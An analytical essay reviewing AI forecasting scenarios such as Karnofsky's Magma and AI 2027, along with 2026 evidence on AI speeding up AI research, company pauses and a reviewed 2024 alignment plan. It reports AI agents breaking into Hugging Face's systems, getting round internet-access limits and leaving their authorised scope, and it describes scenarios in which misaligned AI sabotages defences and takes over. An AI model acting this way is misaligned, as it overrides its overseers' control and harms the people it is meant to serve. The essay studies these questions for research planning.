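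Public measures also leave out unreleased models. Anthropic finished training three such models between July and October 2026, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR included unreleased models when it investigated the company that autumn, and found that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone looking only at public models could still argue that the pace had hardly changed.

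METR is confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause the acceleration. The continuity assumption is consistent with this finding if AI labour counts as research effort, since the inputs then grew too. The assumption has held up so far, but it has become harder to test because nobody has a good independent measure of how much research AI systems contribute. If planners infer that contribution from the progress itself, they can explain away any jump.

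### Is AI accelerating AI research?

DeepMind's assumption that AI might accelerate its own development needed only to be plausible, and the evidence for it is now much stronger. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised that work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate it.

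Such a large change in who leads the work need not change the pace much. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and made no difference to the rest, research would go 1/0.74, or about 1.35, times as fast. Anthropic's published estimates of its own speedup were also below a doubling. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that the company put it at at least 1.5 times in its documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 and 1.7 times in the documentation for Haiku 5.5. METR's later figure was higher because it included newer, unreleased models.

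METR gave several reasons for caution. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the improvement in real work. Progress may also have been unusually slow in the period METR used for comparison. Employees who answered informal polls thought the newest model made them 12 times as productive, which METR treated as very weak evidence. Researchers also told METR they mostly used AI as an assistant and that it made few contributions fully autonomously.

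Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he defended removing much of the evidence from the public version, saying it was commercially sensitive and would show other companies how to go faster. He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis. Ajeya Cotra, whose scenario introduced Magma and who now works at METR, thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" in its own safety policy.

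The signpost for acceleration has therefore probably appeared, but METR considers a wide range possible, from 1.3 to 3 times the old pace. At the lower end the effect is useful but ordinary, while at the upper end AI would already have reached the pace CFG set for automated R&D. The estimate also covers only capabilities, so it does not show whether safety research has accelerated about as much, as Shah and colleagues' plan requires.

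### Can a leading company delay for safety?

Karnofsky's scenario assumes that Magma can safely delay deployment by 6 to 24 months. Companies paused several times in 2026. OpenAI halted part of the training of its latest models for two weeks after its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, and held back its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic stopped its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. In September, OpenAI paused further training of its most capable models after an agent got round limits on its internet access. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, then reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in tests.

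These decisions show that companies will give up weeks, and sometimes a product, when their own systems misbehave, but not that a company can wait six months. The available evidence suggests that it can't, because the AI Futures Project estimated in early 2026 that the leading American company was at most two months ahead. Three of Anthropic's training runs also finished during the months when OpenAI was pausing.

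Company policy now reflects the same pressure. Semafor reported that Anthropic's safety policy, rewritten in February 2026, no longer promises a pause if the company lacks a significant lead over a competitor. So a planner should treat Magma's 6 to 24 months as false for a company acting alone.

Delay by agreement is still possible. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the whole industry to slow down. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while Nvidia's chief executive and President Trump disagreed. If the companies acted on that support, nobody would need a long lead. This assumption differs from Karnofsky's and needs its own signposts, such as whether training runs are actually postponed or scaled down.

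### How AI 2027 was built

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) imagines AI development month by month up to superintelligence. AI approaches full automation of coding in early 2027, China steals the leading company's model, and AI systems improve one another until they far exceed people by the end of the year. After signs of misalignment, a committee decides whether to slow down. In one ending it carries on, and misaligned AI kills nearly everyone in 2030. In the other, the company pauses briefly, switches to a safer design and narrowly succeeds.

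The group wrote the story one period at a time, starting with the period up to mid-2025, until it reached an ending. It then threw the story away and started again. It drew on trend extrapolations, war games and comments from experts. Its members called 2027 the most likely year for AGI, though their median estimates were somewhat later.

In AXRP's *50* (2026), an interview about the scenario, Eli Lifland explained that the group estimated computing power early and put the figures straight into the story. It finished the forecasts of timelines and takeoff much later, when moving events by a year would have required a lot of rewriting, so these forecasts mainly explained a date the story already had. Lifland also described trying to write a happier ending that would work even if alignment needed more than a few months, and failing to find geopolitical assumptions that seemed realistic. This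 failure may be one of the exercise's most useful results for planners, because it shows how much a good outcome on that timeline depends on solving alignment quickly.

### How its authors graded it

In early 2026, AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) compared the story's predictions for 2025 with events. Any planner could copy the method. The forecaster writes down a detailed path, waits, checks whether events are following it, and estimates how fast they are moving relative to it. The forecaster then moves the dates for the rest of the path earlier or later to match.

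Progress on the numerical predictions had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. The story starts in April 2025 and its explosive period runs through 2027, 21 to 33 months later. At 65% of the pace, that becomes about 32 to 51 months, or late 2027 to mid-2029. The group then allowed for slower growth in computing power and staff, which moved the period to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. By July 2026 the group had raised its estimate of the pace to about 75%.

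The predictions behind the average varied widely in accuracy. The best score on a coding benchmark reached 74.5% by mid-2025, when the story predicted 85%, whereas OpenAI's annual revenue reached about $20 billion against a predicted $18 billion. The average also depends on how the group calculates it. Seven of the fifteen numerical predictions were about computing power, and counting each prediction equally gives 75% instead of 65%. Most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule, but an important one was wrong. The story put the leading company three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but the real race was much closer.

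At that point one of the measures furthest behind schedule was how much AI sped up AI research. A reader of the grading correctly warned that this factor seemed crucial to the timing of takeoff and that hardly anyone had good data on it. In August the group wrote that its forecasts had barely changed and that it felt somewhat more confident in them. In November, Lifland and colleagues concluded from METR's report that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be, which put reality five months ahead of AI 2027. Three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their own model had given less than a 4% chance of such a speedup by November.

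The 65% was an average over benchmarks, money and computing power, while the five months refer to one quantity. That quantity determines what happens next in the scenario, so a planner who relied on the average would have been tracking the wrong measure.

### Why detail makes a scenario seem likelier

Adding a detail to a story cannot make the whole story more probable, but people often find the detailed version more plausible because details supply causes and make events easier to picture. In the early 1980s the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to break off diplomatic relations the following year. They asked another group about a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by the same break. The second group gave a higher probability, even though any future with both events also includes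 the break.

A reader might give a 25% chance to takeoff in 2027, 40% to China stealing the leading model first, and 15% to the AI ending up with the particular goals in the story. If these are independent, the chance of all three is 1.5%. Lifland accepts this. He gave the specific goals a chance of perhaps 10 or 20%, and said the group tried to choose the most likely option on the main points and then had to fill in details that were individually improbable.

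He also described the opposite error, in which a writer picks the most likely event each month and produces a story that is too calm. If something extraordinary has a 3% chance of happening in any month, leaving it out is the best guess for each month, but the chance of at least one such event in two years is about 52%. A good scenario therefore includes some improbable events, though those particular events are unlikely to occur.

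The details of a story about future AI matter for research planning only if they change which research to do. Whether the AI in the story uses a bioweapon affects what biologists should prepare for, but not an alignment researcher's plan. That plan changes a great deal depending on whether the leading company is two or nine months ahead.

### Buterin's objection

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, accepted most of the scenario's premises for the sake of argument but disputed its ending. He thought it let one actor's capabilities grow rapidly while everyone else's defences stayed the same. If AI could cover forests and fields with factories and solar farms by 2030, as the scenario describes, he argued that the world's second-strongest AI could surely fill buildings with sensors, lamps and air filters that would stop a pandemic. He wanted more work on such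 defences and on AI that runs on people's own computers and is loyal to them.

Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, agreed that a rival with an aligned superintelligence could counter any particular attack, but doubted that such a rival would exist. By that point in the AI 2027 scenario, companies have merged and the most capable systems are all misaligned, so they would quietly neglect or sabotage the defences that mattered. He thought a defender six months behind would probably lose. He conceded that real events would be messier than the scenario, partly because its length was limited, and challenged Buterin to sketch his own version in a few pages. He expected Buterin to find that by the time anyone could build the defences, misaligned AI would already be able to undermine the people building them.

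Tom Davidson thought a six-month lag mattered less than Kokotajlo supposed, because factories and other physical projects take years. He also suggested that human experts could list the best defences themselves. If an AI kept missing good ideas that the experts found, people would have reason to suspect it.

Kokotajlo said he would be more hopeful if several American companies stayed within three months of one another, and the grading suggests they have. He also required that at least one of them have an aligned AI, and he thought aligning it would delay that company by more than three months. So the dispute now depends more on alignment than on the size of the lead. If Buterin is right, a single company that solved alignment could protect everybody, and planners should give much more weight to methods that at least one company would adopt.

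### The plan of 2024, reviewed in 2026

Few groups check their past strategies as openly as forecasters check their predicted dates. *Have we already lost?* (2026) is an exception. It is a set of three posts written quickly in April for LessWrong, a forum where many alignment researchers publish. Its author helped write an early proposal for responsible scaling policies, in which companies promise to stop developing AI if tests show dangers they cannot handle.

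As the author understood it in 2024, the plan had three stages. First, voluntary commitments by companies would provide time. A large lead for a careful company could also do this, but was less attractive. Developers would then build AI that could make researchers two or three times as productive, using whatever methods kept it aligned or under control. Finally, people would use its work to find solutions for far more capable AI. The last stage received the least attention, and many people hoped to improvise it.

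The plan assumed that nobody could halt AI development soon, that companies would nevertheless accept conditional limits, that people could not solve alignment without AI's help, and that imperfect AI could provide that help if researchers specified the problems well enough. The author now thinks that much of this has gone badly:

- Companies' voluntary commitments seem unlikely to hold. Most companies wrote weaker policies than Anthropic's, Anthropic then loosened its own, and xAI had plausibly already broken its policy by early 2026.
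- Progress has been fast enough that nobody can rule out nearly full automation of coding by 2028, which leaves less time for everything else.
- Ambitious research has not paid off in a big way. The examples include efforts to reverse engineer whole networks and the Alignment Research Center's work on eliciting latent knowledge.
- Most of the field's skilled people now work at Anthropic, so a mistake by one company could affect nearly all of them.
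- The US government openly opposes much AI safety work and has made international cooperation harder.

*Have we already lost?* answers no, because simple, improvised alignment methods have worked better than the author expected, Anthropic seems more likely to reach and keep a lead, and governments outside the United States may have more influence than they once seemed to. One reader objected that the plan it discusses belonged to one circle of researchers, while others had pursued different plans. Another disputed the claim that the field does not exist independently of Anthropic.

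Of the assumptions about how the plan would work, the second, that companies would accept binding conditions, has failed most clearly and was the easiest to monitor. A planner in 2024 could have written down that any leading company weakening its stopping rule would show the assumption was failing, and funded other ways of gaining time as a hedge. The assumptions about using AI for research have not failed, but the stage in which they matter most has barely begun.

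### Have repeated nearcasts taught anyone much?

Karnofsky hoped people would learn by repeating nearcasts every few years. Estimates of how long the leading company could delay have clearly shortened. In 2022 Karnofsky gave it 6 to 24 months. In 2025 Hobbhahn allowed at most three, and Greenblatt gave a company acting alone two to nine. Events have since supported the shorter figures. The research these planners recommend has changed much less, and all of them want better audits, closer monitoring and stronger security.

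Forecasters have had good feedback on their assumptions about the speed of AI progress. The AI Futures Project lengthened its forecasts during 2025 and shortened them three times in 2026, giving reasons each time. Other forecasters also made their errors easy to see. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Todd found that his 2025 account of what drives progress had held up, but that the numerical forecasts he derived from it were too slow. This is a reason to trust claims about what drives progress more than predicted dates.

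Feedback on alignment itself has been poor. No company has yet had to judge whether a system more capable than its staff is safe to deploy, which is the decisive event in the nearcasts, so nobody knows whether the recommended audits would catch a system like Alex. Anthropic's deliberately misaligned models provide some practice, but researchers designed their misalignment for auditors to find.

The interval Karnofsky suggested is also too long now. The AI Futures Project began updating its forecasts every few months and was still badly surprised in November 2026, because the decisive evidence was inside a company and the group did not see it until METR published it. Earlier access for outside evaluators might have prevented this, but more frequent forecasting would not have.
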